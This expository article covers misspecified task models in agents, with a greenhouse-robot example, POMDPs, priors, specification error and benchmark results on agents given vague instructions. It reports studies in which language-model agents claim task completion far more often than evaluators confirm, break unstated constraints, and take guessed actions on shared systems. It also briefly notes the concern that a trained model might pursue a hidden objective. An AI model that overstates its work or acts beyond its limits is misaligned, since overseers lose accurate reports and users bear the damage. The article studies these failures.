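# Problem misspecification in agents: task models supplied by designers and problem formulations learned by agents

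## What a task model contains and who supplies it

An artificial agent is a program or machine that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions to bring about some result. To choose well, it needs a task model, which describes the situations that can arise, what the agent's actions do, what counts as success, and how its sensor readings relate to the actual situation. A person can write this model in advance, including any uncertainty about the task, or the agent can learn some or all of it from data and experience. Either way, the model can be wrong, and an agent that follows it perfectly can still fail to do what its builders wanted.

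*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes between a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer, who can be one engineer or a whole company, has preferences about how events unfold in the environment. The designer builds the agent and decides whether to deploy it. The environment usually includes the agent's own motors and sensors, because a wheel can slip and a sensor can misread regardless of what the program commands.

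In an invented example, a robot looks after a bed of plants in a greenhouse. Each night the soil dries out with probability θ, independently of other nights. Each morning, before it has that day's soil reading, the robot either waters, for a loss of 1, or waits, for a loss of 2 if the soil has dried and 0 if it hasn't. Afterwards a moisture sensor reports whether the soil had dried, whichever action the robot took, and by evening the soil is moist again. If p is the probability of dry soil, waiting has an average loss of 2p, so watering is better only if p exceeds 0.5. The true value of θ is 0.45, so the robot should wait every morning, for an average loss of 0.9 instead of 1. The designer doesn't know the true value and believes that θ is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability.

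### The parts of a task model

The standard way to write out a task model in full is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces the idea to work by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971, and calls it possibly the most general representation for a single agent planning under uncertainty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduced it to AI researchers with the example of a robot that has to find its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or stays where it is when it should move, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors. It can't observe its position directly, so it has to keep a running estimate and act on that.

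"Partially observable" refers to this last difficulty, and "Markov" to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The model has the following parts, with costs written as negative rewards.

| Part | What it states | What the claim is about | In the greenhouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | The situations that can arise | Environment | Soil dry or moist in the morning |
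| Actions | What the agent can do | Environment | Water or wait |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | Environment | Soil dries overnight with probability θ |
| Starting state | Where things stand at the outset, or a distribution over that | Environment | Moist on the first evening |
| Reward | How good each action is in each state | Goal | −1 for watering; −2 for waiting on dry soil; 0 for waiting on moist soil |
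| Discount factor | How much later rewards count against earlier ones | Goal | Any value |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each sensor reading is in each state | Sensors | The reading is always right |

The last row is the observation model. The distinction in the third column matters because different evidence bears on different rows. A long record of mornings will correct a wrong value of θ, but it contains no information about how much the designer minds a dry bed.

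The sorting isn't perfectly clean. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, which looks like a statement about the designer's patience. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the same sum also gives the expected total reward if the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, and that is a statement about the environment. (In the greenhouse γ makes no difference, since this morning's action changes neither tomorrow's soil nor what the sensor will report.)

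Not every part of a task model gets the same scrutiny. In the partially observable version of their framework, Marklund and colleagues treat the transitions, observation model, starting state and reward as uncertain, and hold the states, actions, possible observations and discount factor fixed. This convention is convenient, but designers can get the fixed parts wrong too. For example, two soil states may be too few if the plants can also be waterlogged.

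### Policies, priors and updating

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to what it does next. "Always wait" is a policy, and so is "water if yesterday's reading was dry". Since the record of what the agent has seen grows without limit, Kaelbling and colleagues replace it with a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. If the agent computes it properly, the belief state holds everything in the record that bears on the present state. The computation is Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new probability of being in state s′ is

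b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where b is the old belief, T gives the transition probabilities, O is the observation model, and the sum runs over all the states s that the agent might have been in. In words: work out how likely the agent was to end up in s′, multiply by how likely s′ was to produce the reading, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Their worked example is a row of four cells with the goal in the third; the other three look alike. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west. If there is no room to move, the agent stays put. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells, moves east and doesn't see the goal. The probabilities that it is now in cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability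 that it is in cell four rises to 0.74.

The formula uses T and O, so the belief is only as accurate as they are. Kaelbling and colleagues say that planning starts from "a complete and correct model", and they raise an apparent problem that shows why the model must be correct. An agent that plans over belief states seems to collect reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model and so matches the true probabilities. This answer is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. An agent with a wrong observation model could calculate a high reward for being in a state that it isn't in.

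The office robot has a correct map and is unsure only of its location. The greenhouse designer is unsure about a number in the model, but the same arithmetic applies. A prior is a probability distribution over possible environments, goals or sensor behaviours before any data arrive. The designer's prior puts 0.5 on θ = 0.2 and 0.5 on θ = 0.6. On the first morning the robot uses the average, 0.4, as the probability of dry soil and calculates an expected loss of 0.8 from waiting. It waits, which is the right action, though its reason is slightly wrong.

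Suppose the sensor reports that the soil has dried. This report has probability 0.6 if θ = 0.6 and 0.2 if θ = 0.2, so the odds in favour of θ = 0.6 triple and its probability rises to 0.75. The chance of dry soil tomorrow is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the point of indifference. A second dry night raises the probability of θ = 0.6 to 0.9 and the chance of dry soil to 0.56, so the robot waters. If θ is really 0.45, the first two nights are both dry about one time in five.

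No series of readings will lead this robot to 0.45. Its prior gives that value zero probability, and Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it stays at zero. An agent's hypothesis space is the set of possibilities to which it can give nonzero probability, which here contains only 0.2 and 0.6. Learning theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the truth lies in this set. The greenhouse designer has made this assumption without noticing, and it is false because 0.45 is not in the set.

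### Specification and computation

Filling in the table is the first of two steps in what Dennis (2023) calls the problem specification paradigm, in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*. In the first step, specification, the designer translates a vague real problem, such as getting an agent to walk across a room, into an explicit one, such as finding the best policy for a particular decision process. In the second step, computation, an algorithm solves the explicit problem, which serves as the definition of success. The explicit problem has to settle every vagueness and every empirical uncertainty, so that only calculation remains. In the greenhouse example, the calculation takes one line, and all the difficulty is in choosing the values 0.2 and 0.6.

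Here, a problem specification is a task model, or an instruction standing in for one, that a designer has written down for an agent to solve. It is misspecified if it claims something false, such as that θ is one of two numbers when it is a third. It is underspecified if it claims nothing false but leaves out something true and relevant. Dennis uses the term "specification error" for the value the designer loses because the agent solved the written problem instead of the true one. As a pragmatic simplification, Dennis considers only the designer's interests and leaves the other people whom a system affects for later work.

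Researchers draw the line between the steps in different places. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use a split similar to Dennis's, which they call define-optimize and credit to Christiano and Shah, but they count more as specification. For an agent that learns by trial and error, they include the training environment, the reward function and the training algorithm, while Dennis would put the algorithm under computation.

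Dennis argues more broadly that the first step, specification, has become the bottleneck. Faster hardware, better algorithms and more data have made computation easier, leading to results in Go, poker, image classification and language. Specification, meanwhile, has become harder as applications have become more ambitious. Systems learn bias from recidivism data or rely on spurious patterns in medical images, and correcting them requires specifying ideas like fairness and privacy that are hard to define formally. Dennis says that progress in whole research fields depends on someone specifying one thing: the right prior over environments for work on exploration, the true reward function for work on alignment, or a correct model of the human for work on human-robot interaction. He concludes that researchers should design their algorithms around what people can actually specify, much as engineers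 give up some theoretical manoeuvrability to build fighter jets that a pilot can control.

Dennis argues from examples and doesn't measure the resources either step takes. The claim that computation takes few resources also needs qualifying. A five-step plan with two actions and two possible observations has 31 decision points, so there are more than two billion different plans. Most are useless, and good algorithms discard them early, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that an exact method whose running time stayed polynomial in all the relevant sizes would prove that two complexity classes, NP and RP, are equal, which few theorists expect. Dennis avoids this difficulty by assuming that the computing "has been, or can be, done". This is a fair way to isolate the first step for study, but the assumption doesn't hold for every planning problem.

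*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) cites 2021 industrial case studies by Bosch and colleagues, in which the main obstacle to getting machine-learning models into production was ambiguity in specifying the desired outcome. *4D-ARE* (2026) describes the same problem in agents built on language models. It argues that popular methods for step-by-step reasoning address how an agent should think while it runs, but depend on someone having already decided what it should think about. This diagnosis comes from people proposing a specification method, so it warrants some caution, but it matches the case studies.

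*Specula* (2026) offers some evidence on whether AI systems could take over the first step as well. It deals with formal specifications of software written in TLA+, a language engineers use to check concurrent systems. It cites a benchmark in which coding agents wrote models that reproduced known bugs in five real systems. But it also reports that models written directly by AI often omitted important behaviours and allowed states that the real system never reaches, and that the agents could not reliably choose the level of detail without an expert. Its remedy is to run the agents in loops, feeding back each mismatch between model and code. This requires code to check against, and a designer's wishes usually exist in no such checkable form, so the software results probably overstate how well the same agents would model a goal.

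### Supplied and learned formulations

A learned problem formulation, unlike a supplied task model, is one that the agent itself constructs or revises from data, interaction or language. The difference is a matter of degree. The greenhouse designer could set θ = 0.4 and leave nothing to learn. The designer in the example supplies two candidate values and a prior, and the robot learns which value fits better. A third designer might allow any θ between 0 and 1, and a fourth might leave the robot to discover whether the nights are independent, or which features of the soil are worth tracking. The fourth robot constructs much of its own task model, but its designer has still chosen the sensors, the learning method and some signal of success.

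How much the designer supplies can differ from one part of the task model to another. Kenton and colleagues describe systems that learn the objective from human feedback, so that nobody has to hard-code it. People judge examples of behaviour, a reward model is fitted to their judgments, and the system is then trained using that model. The designer therefore supplies a procedure for learning the goal from data rather than the goal itself.

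It is harder to say who supplies the task model for agents built on language models. According to *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), such agents typically work from task instructions, guidelines, output schemas and reusable skills. An instruction such as "keep the bed healthy and don't waste water" takes the place of a table of transition probabilities, and the language model fills in the rest from its training. Li and colleagues observe that in most such systems the same model also judges the outcome and declares the job finished. On a benchmark called Skills-Bench, agents claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official evaluator passed their work, which means that they largely applied their own standard of success to the instructions they were given.

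*Agentic Problem Frames* goes further and argues that nobody can fully specify the task for such an agent at design time, so the system has to complete the specification at run time, using the domain knowledge available then. This is an engineering proposal, not a measured result, and it doesn't hold for every agent, since the greenhouse robot's specification was complete, and wrong, before the first night. But an agent that works from a sentence of instructions has to fill in some of its task model at run time, and the practical choice is which parts to leave open.

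## How a designer's uncertainty is written into an agent

A designer who leaves part of a task model open has to give the agent some way of handling the possibilities. The greenhouse designer does this with a prior over two values of θ. This prior is the designer's opinion about θ as well as part of the robot's program, but a designer could program a prior that differs from their opinion.

### Whose uncertainty a prior expresses

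Researchers commonly interpret a prior as the agent's own initial beliefs. Marklund and colleagues point out that the designer usually supplies those beliefs, so under this interpretation the prior is just another component of the algorithm. It then makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to its prior, because the prior is part of what is being evaluated. They instead use "prior" to mean the uncertainty of the designer or a third party, and score an agent by the return that person would expect from it.

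Suppose the greenhouse designer still thinks 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely, but cautiously installs a prior that puts all its weight on 0.6. The robot now waters every morning, for a loss of 1. This is optimal relative to the installed prior, under which waiting has an expected loss of 1.2. Relative to the designer's own opinion, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, so the robot loses 0.2 more than it needs to on the first morning. A robot that calculates correctly will act optimally relative to any prior it is given, including one that its designer thinks absurd.

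The designer's opinion isn't an infallible judge either. Here it excludes the true value, 0.45, so a robot could do as well as possible by the designer's lights and still do badly in the actual greenhouse. Marklund and colleagues settle whose beliefs to use for the evaluation, which is a separate matter from whether those beliefs are any good. But they want to analyse agents before anyone deploys them, and at that stage somebody's beliefs are all there is to go on. (They also average over the agents that the designer might end up building, so strictly their score belongs to the design process and not to the finished program.)

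### Missing facts and unfinished descriptions

Marklund and colleagues divide the designer's uncertainty into two kinds. Empirical uncertainty, a term they take from Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 work on logical induction, is ignorance of the facts. Specification uncertainty comes from not having put enough time and effort into writing the facts down. A designer has no empirical uncertainty about the transition probabilities if, given enough time, they could write the correct ones in a language such as Python. But before they start, they can't tell which of the many possible programs is correct, and this uncertainty also amounts to a probability distribution over models.

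The uncertainty about θ is empirical, because the designer can't work out by thinking alone that the soil dries on 45% of nights. Specification uncertainty would arise if the greenhouse had forty valves and the designer knew which bed each valve fed but hadn't yet typed in the list.

According to Marklund and colleagues, uncertainty about the reward is always of the second kind. They assume that people can in principle specify their own preferences, given long enough, so a designer who is unsure of the right reward function hasn't finished working it out. For example, the loss of 2 for a dry bed is the designer's first estimate, and on reflection they might change it to 3. The robot should then water whenever the probability of dry soil exceeds one third, and waiting at 0.45 becomes a mistake. The designer might discover this by spending an afternoon reconsidering the loss, but not by collecting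 more moisture readings.

The assumption is a strong one. It requires the preferences to be the designer's own, since a company that builds robots for growers has to find out what growers want, and that is an ordinary empirical question. It also requires that the preferences can take the form of a reward function at all. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when they can. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of rational choice:

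- completeness: the designer has some verdict on every pair of options, even if it is indifference
- transitivity: the preferences don't go round in a circle
- independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them
- continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one

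These four axioms guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function and discount reproduce those preferences.

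Ordinary wishes can break these rules. A designer might want as few dry beds as possible, provided that the robot waters on no more than half of all mornings on average. This designer prefers never watering to always watering, because always watering breaks the limit. Independence requires that preference to stay the same when each option is replaced by a coin toss between it and never watering. The first option is unchanged by this, but the second becomes an equal chance of always or never watering, which respects the limit on average and leaves fewer dry beds. The designer now prefers the second option, so independence fails. Bowling and colleagues use a constrained problem of this form as one of their test cases. No reward function can represent such a designer's wishes, so a prior over reward functions gives them zero probability, however many functions it covers.

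### Writing the prior down

The most direct way to put uncertainty into an agent is to make the prior part of the model it plans with. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how to do this by treating the unknown numbers as a hidden part of the state. Learning how the world works then becomes the same kind of problem as working out which corridor the office robot is in. The resulting model is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which the survey credits to Duff (2002). Its states combine the physical situation with what the agent has learned so far.

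Usually the agent can store what it has learned as counts of how often each next state followed each state and action. To estimate the probability of a next state, it divides that state's count by the total for the same starting state and action. The designer enters prior knowledge by starting the counts above zero. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) recommends this form of prior, called a Dirichlet distribution, because it is flexible and easy to update.

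In the greenhouse, a designer could start the robot with a tally of two dry nights and three moist ones. The mean is 0.4, the same as for the two-value prior, and only the mean matters for a single decision, so this robot also waits on the first morning. After one dry night its estimate is 3/6, where watering and waiting are equally good. After two it is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the robot waters. Up to this point it acts like the robot with two candidate values. But after 100 nights, 45 of them dry, it waits again because its estimate is 47/105, or about 0.45, a number the two-value robot can never settle on.

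The mean doesn't determine how much new evidence will change the robot's estimate. Starting tallies of 20 and 30 also give 0.4, but two dry nights then raise the estimate only to 0.42, so the robot keeps waiting. A designer who thinks the answer is "about 0.4" still has to decide how many nights of evidence that opinion should count as.

Since the agent's knowledge is part of the state, it can plan ahead over what it will know. The greenhouse robot gains nothing from such planning, because its sensor reports every day whatever the robot does. Suppose instead that the sensor worked only on mornings when the robot waited. The two-value robot has seen one dry night, so its probability of dry soil is 0.5, and two mornings remain. If it waters now, it learns nothing and expects a total loss of 2. If it waits, it expects a loss of 1 today and gets a reading. A dry reading raises the probability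 to 0.56, and the robot waters tomorrow for a loss of 1. A moist reading lowers the probability to 0.44, and the robot waits again for an expected loss of 0.88. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 1.94, which is 0.06 less than if it waters now, so the robot should wait. The tallies can grow without limit, so the full planning problem has infinitely many states, but an agent can still solve it exactly for a limited number of steps ahead.

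The same method can cover unreliable sensors. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the agent keeps tallies for sensor readings as well as for changes of state. Because the agent never sees the state directly, it can't be sure of the tallies and has to treat them as hidden too. However, this work typically assumes that the designer chose the reward and that the agent knows it.

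The tallies therefore represent uncertainty about the environment and the sensors. Designers usually represent no uncertainty about the goal, which gives every reward except the chosen one probability zero. A designer can put a prior on the reward as well, and some safety proposals depend on it. The lists also stay fixed. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) notes that the actions and possible observations are the same as in the original problem. A greenhouse robot that keeps tallies can learn any value of θ, but it cannot represent dry nights that come in runs.

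*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) makes clear that the resulting plan is best only with respect to the prior. Its expected performance in the real environment can't exceed that of an agent that knew the true model from the start. A designer who doesn't trust any particular probabilities can supply a set of models without them, but then the agent needs a different rule for choosing a plan.

### Training on many environments

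A designer can also avoid writing a prior. In memory-based meta-learning, the designer trains a neural network on many different tasks, and the network has enough memory to adapt within each one. For the greenhouse, a simulator would generate thousands of beds, half with θ = 0.2 and half with θ = 0.6, and training would reward the network for low losses without any label for the type of bed. The network can do well only by responding to the readings as Bayes' rule prescribes. A fully trained network would wait on the first morning and water after two dry nights, though nobody had given it the numbers 0.2 and 0.6.

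*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) sets out the theory that a network that minimises its average loss over tasks with a hidden parameter behaves indistinguishably from one that computes the probabilities explicitly, and so acts as if it held beliefs about that parameter. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction problems and bandits, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that one system could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the method might also work for families of tasks that nobody can model tractably. Designers would most want it for those tasks, but it is much harder there to check the network against the correct answer.

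The training distribution is therefore a prior, whether or not the designer thinks of it as one. If the simulator draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1 by default, the prior has a mean of 0.5, and the robot is indifferent on its first morning. The variety of simulated beds represents uncertainty about the environment, and the variety of simulated faults represents uncertainty about the sensors. If the simulated sensor is always right, the robot learns to rely on its sensor completely. The goal is usually fixed, with the training code computing the same reward in every task. A designer could vary the reward, but the network could learn to adapt only if its observations during a task indicated which reward applied.

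Anything the simulator never generates has probability zero, though this means something slightly different from zero probability in an explicit prior. If a robot has an explicit two-value prior, anyone can calculate in advance how it will respond to a bed with θ = 0.45. But the theory of meta-learning describes average performance on the training tasks, and a network's behaviour outside them depends on how it happens to generalise. Kenton and colleagues discuss an especially troubling possibility that Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. The trained model might itself be an optimiser, and might pursue a different objective from the training objective once it left the training distribution.

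### Instructions to a language model

The greenhouse instruction to keep the bed healthy and not waste water gives no probabilities and no relative weights for dry soil and wasted water. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together don't determine a single intended sequence of actions, so whether the same instruction is adequate depends on the setting. Where it is inadequate, the agent has to fill the gaps before it can act. If it decides that a dry bed is three times as bad as a watering, it will water on the first morning, and its completed task model is misspecified even though the instruction wasn't.

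Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how agents perform when different parts of their instructions are missing. They took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and made versions of each in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were ambiguous or absent. Five models, each in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), attempted every version three times. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and respected the intended constraints, whether or not these were stated.

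| Instructions | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice, and the work mostly stalls, but an agent with no stated constraints finishes as often as ever, and nothing in the result shows that anything was wrong. The zero in the last row is partly due to the study's design, because the tasks included tempting tools that broke the hidden rules, and an agent can't be sure of a rule that nobody has told it. It could ask, but Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as with complete instructions, success without stated constraints would have reached only 3.2%, compared with 36.6% for missing goals. Ambiguous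 constraints did much less damage than missing ones, with 33.7% of runs succeeding before any such adjustment.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested more fairly whether agents meet unstated requirements, because the agents could discover the constraints by exploring the environment. The best of 16 models still passed only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Language models simulated the environments, so simulation errors may have caused some of the failures.

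Agents also fill gaps with little regard to how much harm a wrong guess would do. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch, and varied how clearly the instruction named the target. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted ended with the right action and nothing more. With the vaguest descriptions ("the old one"), this fell to 8.6%. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the operation on a contained system, and in 64.0% when it placed the operation on a shared system where a mistake would spread. An agent that weighed expected harm would have been more careful on the shared system, just as the greenhouse robot should water at a lower probability of dry soil when leaving a bed dry would do more harm. The agents ran on small or inexpensive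 models with no human confirmation, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger models or to supervised use.

*LHAW* (2026) describes a similar pattern in long office tasks, where missing context led agents to make systematically incorrect assumptions. It scores each removable piece of an instruction for how critical it is and how easy it is to guess. Guessability measures, in effect, how well the model's implicit prior matches the designer's intention. The person who left out the information may also not notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) warns that research agents given vague queries may return a well-cited answer to a different question, usually with no sign that information was missing.

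When the designer gives the agent instructions, nearly all the uncertainty goes into the language model. Its training determines what it assumes about the environment and the goal, except where it looks something up or asks. The greenhouse instruction doesn't mention the sensor, so the model also decides how far to trust the sensor. A language model gives some probability to nearly any text, so formally almost nothing has probability zero. But the designer can't read those probabilities off the model, and an interpretation that the agent neither acts on nor asks about might as well have probability zero.

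### Giving the agent a different reward

Each of these methods tries to pass on the designer's goal as faithfully as possible, which can be a mistake when the agent has limited memory or foresight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, distinguish the objective reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the designer chooses as part of the agent's design. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads the agent to earn the most objective reward, given its other fixed features, such as how far ahead it can plan. The objective reward is always one of the candidates, so the best internal reward can't do worse than a copy of it.

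One of their experiments puts a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan indefinitely far ahead, but it sees only its own location, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm where it stands. It doesn't remember which corridors it recently found empty, and it treats each observation as the complete state.

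With the designer's own reward, 1 for a worm and 0 otherwise, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step. The first bird did worse probably because it kept returning to the corridor where it had last eaten, the one place where the next worm never appears. Sorg and colleagues then searched over internal rewards that combined eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The best one put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, and with it the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate 0.1153. With the novelty bonus, the bird therefore reached about two thirds of the best performance, even though its model was still useless for predicting where the food was.

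The advantage depends on the agent's limits. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no internal reward beat the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of any agent without such limits. A tuned reward can also work in an environment it wasn't tuned for. In two further grids, which the bird could not model accurately, a reward tuned on the first let the bird average 0.0782 worms per step in the second, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned there and 0.0335 for the designer's own.

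To find these rewards, Sorg and colleagues ran each candidate agent in the environment and counted the worms. They therefore needed a working simulator and an exact statement of the designer's goal. Their method can compensate for an agent's limitations, but a designer who hasn't yet worked out what to count can't score the candidates.

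## The cost of writing down the wrong problem

Sorg and colleagues judged each internal reward by how many worms the bird ate, not by how closely it matched the designer's own reward. Dennis applies the same test to the reward, the designer's description of the environment, and the rule for handling uncertainty. On this view, a specification is good to the extent that solving it serves the designer. He wants such a test because researchers can't otherwise settle disputes about specifications. For example, robust Markov decision processes protect an agent from small errors in the transition probabilities but make it more cautious. Researchers who disagree about whether the protection is worth the caution have no agreed statement that either side could try to prove.

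### The designer's choice

Dennis calls the designer's choice a specification design problem and describes it with six parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the greenhouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent's possible actions | Water or wait |
| Θ | The possible values of whatever is unknown or unspecified | Any drying probability from 0 to 1 |
| U | How good each action is for each of those values | The losses, with a minus sign |
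| w | The true distribution over those values | All the weight on 0.45 |
| X | The specifications that the designer could write | "θ is 0.2 or 0.6", "θ is between 0 and 1", and so on |
| opt | The method that turns a specification into a policy | Bayes' rule, then the action with the lower expected loss |

Everyone knows all of these except w, which the designer knows and the solution method doesn't. The designer picks a specification P from X, and opt turns it into a policy, π(P). If π* is the best policy under w, the specification error is

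SE(P) = E[U(π*)] − E[U(π(P))]

where both averages use w. The first term is the same whatever the designer writes, so minimising the error is the same as maximising the designer's expected utility.

The greenhouse designer wrote "θ is 0.2 or 0.6". The value 0.6 predicts the readings better than 0.2, so in the long run the robot settles on 0.6 and waters every morning. Watering costs 1 and waiting would cost 0.9 on average, so the specification error is 0.1 a morning.

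Some specification error is unavoidable because nobody can describe the whole world. Dennis compares the designer to a program that compresses a photograph into a JPEG, discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss and relying on the decoder to fill it in. A designer can likewise leave out whatever the agent will fill in without causing harm.

### False claims and missing claims

To separate the harm done by false claims from the harm done by omissions, Dennis assumes that every specification amounts to a list of claims. Each claim gives a value for some feature of the true distribution, such as the average speed of a car. The corrected specification covers the same features but gives each one its true value. It therefore contains nothing false, but it still leaves out whatever the original left out. If π(C) is the policy it produces, adding and subtracting its utility splits the error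 in two:

SE(P) = (E[U(π*)] − E[U(π(C))]) + (E[U(π(C))] − E[U(π(P))])

The first bracket is the underspecification error, which would remain even if every written claim were true. The second is the misspecification error, which comes from the false claims.

In the greenhouse, the designer's claim is about which values θ can take. The corrected claim is "θ is 0.45", and a robot given that claim waits every morning, as it should. The underspecification error is therefore zero, and all of the 0.1 a morning is misspecification error.

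Suppose the designer had instead written "θ is somewhere between 0 and 1". This is true, so it causes no misspecification error. If the robot starts by treating all the values as equally likely, it waters only when it has seen more dry nights than moist ones. When the numbers are equal, it is indifferent, and we assume it waits. Each night, the number of dry nights minus the number of moist ones rises by one with probability 0.45 and falls by one with probability 0.55. Even if the robot runs forever, this difference is above zero on an average of only 45 mornings. The robot loses 0.1 on each of them, so its expected loss from the omission is 4.5 over its whole life. The robot given the false claim loses a little over 30 in its first year and continues to lose 0.1 a morning.

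Misspecification error measures what the designer would gain by replacing a false claim with the truth, rather than by just deleting it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in language-model agents, gives an example from software repair. People who report a bug often add their own theory of its cause, and when the theory is wrong, agents frequently follow it. Deleting the theory would leave the report underspecified. Replacing it with the real cause would help the agent more, but anyone who knew the real cause would probably have included it already.

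### What one more true claim is worth

Dennis measures the omission of a claim by the claim's specification value, which is the designer's expected utility when the agent has the claim minus the expected utility when it doesn't. The standard value of information, introduced by Howard, is similar but relies on a prior. Dennis argues that using a prior would lead to an infinite regress, since the prior is one of the things the designer has to specify, so he uses the true distribution instead.

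His examples are tests with two true-or-false questions, taken by an agent that guesses when it doesn't know the answer. If the first question is worth 10 points and the second 3, telling the agent the first answer raises its expected score by 5 points, and telling it the second raises it by 1.5. Under other scoring rules, the value of one answer depends on whether the agent has the other.

| Scoring rule | Expected score with no answers | With one answer | With both |
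| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points if either is right | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 points only if both are right | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Under the first rule, the second answer is worth nothing once the agent has the first. Under the second rule, it is worth 5 points, twice as much as the first. Dennis defines the relative specification value of a claim as its value to an agent that already has another claim. He also defines the overlap between two claims as the sum of their separate values minus the value of having both. The overlap is 2.5 under the first rule and −2.5 under the second.

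He proves that a claim's value equals its relative value plus the overlap, so the values combine like areas in a Venn diagram, except that the shared area can be negative. He also proves that the overlap equals the value of knowing that at least one of the claims is true, minus the value that appears only when the agent has both. With these definitions, the underspecification error of a true specification is the relative value of everything true that it leaves out.

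Results from *LHAW* resemble those under the second scoring rule. *LHAW* deleted pieces of the instructions for tasks in which agents use software tools, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with full instructions, 60.5% with one piece missing and 38.7% with two missing. GPT-5.2 solved 100%, 44.7% and 40.3%. For all five models, the first deletion lowered the success rate more than the second, as happens when an agent can't succeed without every piece. The comparison is rough because the one-piece and two-piece deletions came from different sets of task versions.

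Different omissions can cause different kinds of loss. In the computer tasks that Huang and colleagues tested, missing goals mostly stalled the work, and missing constraints led to broken rules. Ambiguous or missing context raised average use per run by 66,600 tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. To say which omission is worst, a designer needs a utility function that weighs an unfinished job against a broken rule and a larger bill.

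Some omissions don't make the decision worse. In Dennis's "broken brakes" example, your brakes fail as you drive slowly down a hill. The car is gaining speed, and there is a cliff at the bottom. You can stop only by steering into a wall, either 200 metres ahead or 800 metres ahead. You don't know the speed, what safety systems the car has, or how badly either crash would hurt you, so you can't fill in any of the payoffs. The first wall is still the best choice, because the car will only go faster, so the second crash can't be better than the first, and both are better than the cliff.

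This description is severely underspecified, but its underspecification error is zero. A false claim about the speed would also be harmless, because the first wall is the best choice at any speed. But a driver who falsely believed the car could stop before the cliff might go over it. An omission also matters if it affects the choice, as leaving out whether the brakes worked would. Adding the speed or the safety systems to the original description couldn't improve the decision and could introduce an error. Similarly, if a dry bed in the greenhouse cost 0.8 instead of 2, the designer could leave out θ, because waiting would be better than watering at every possible value of θ.

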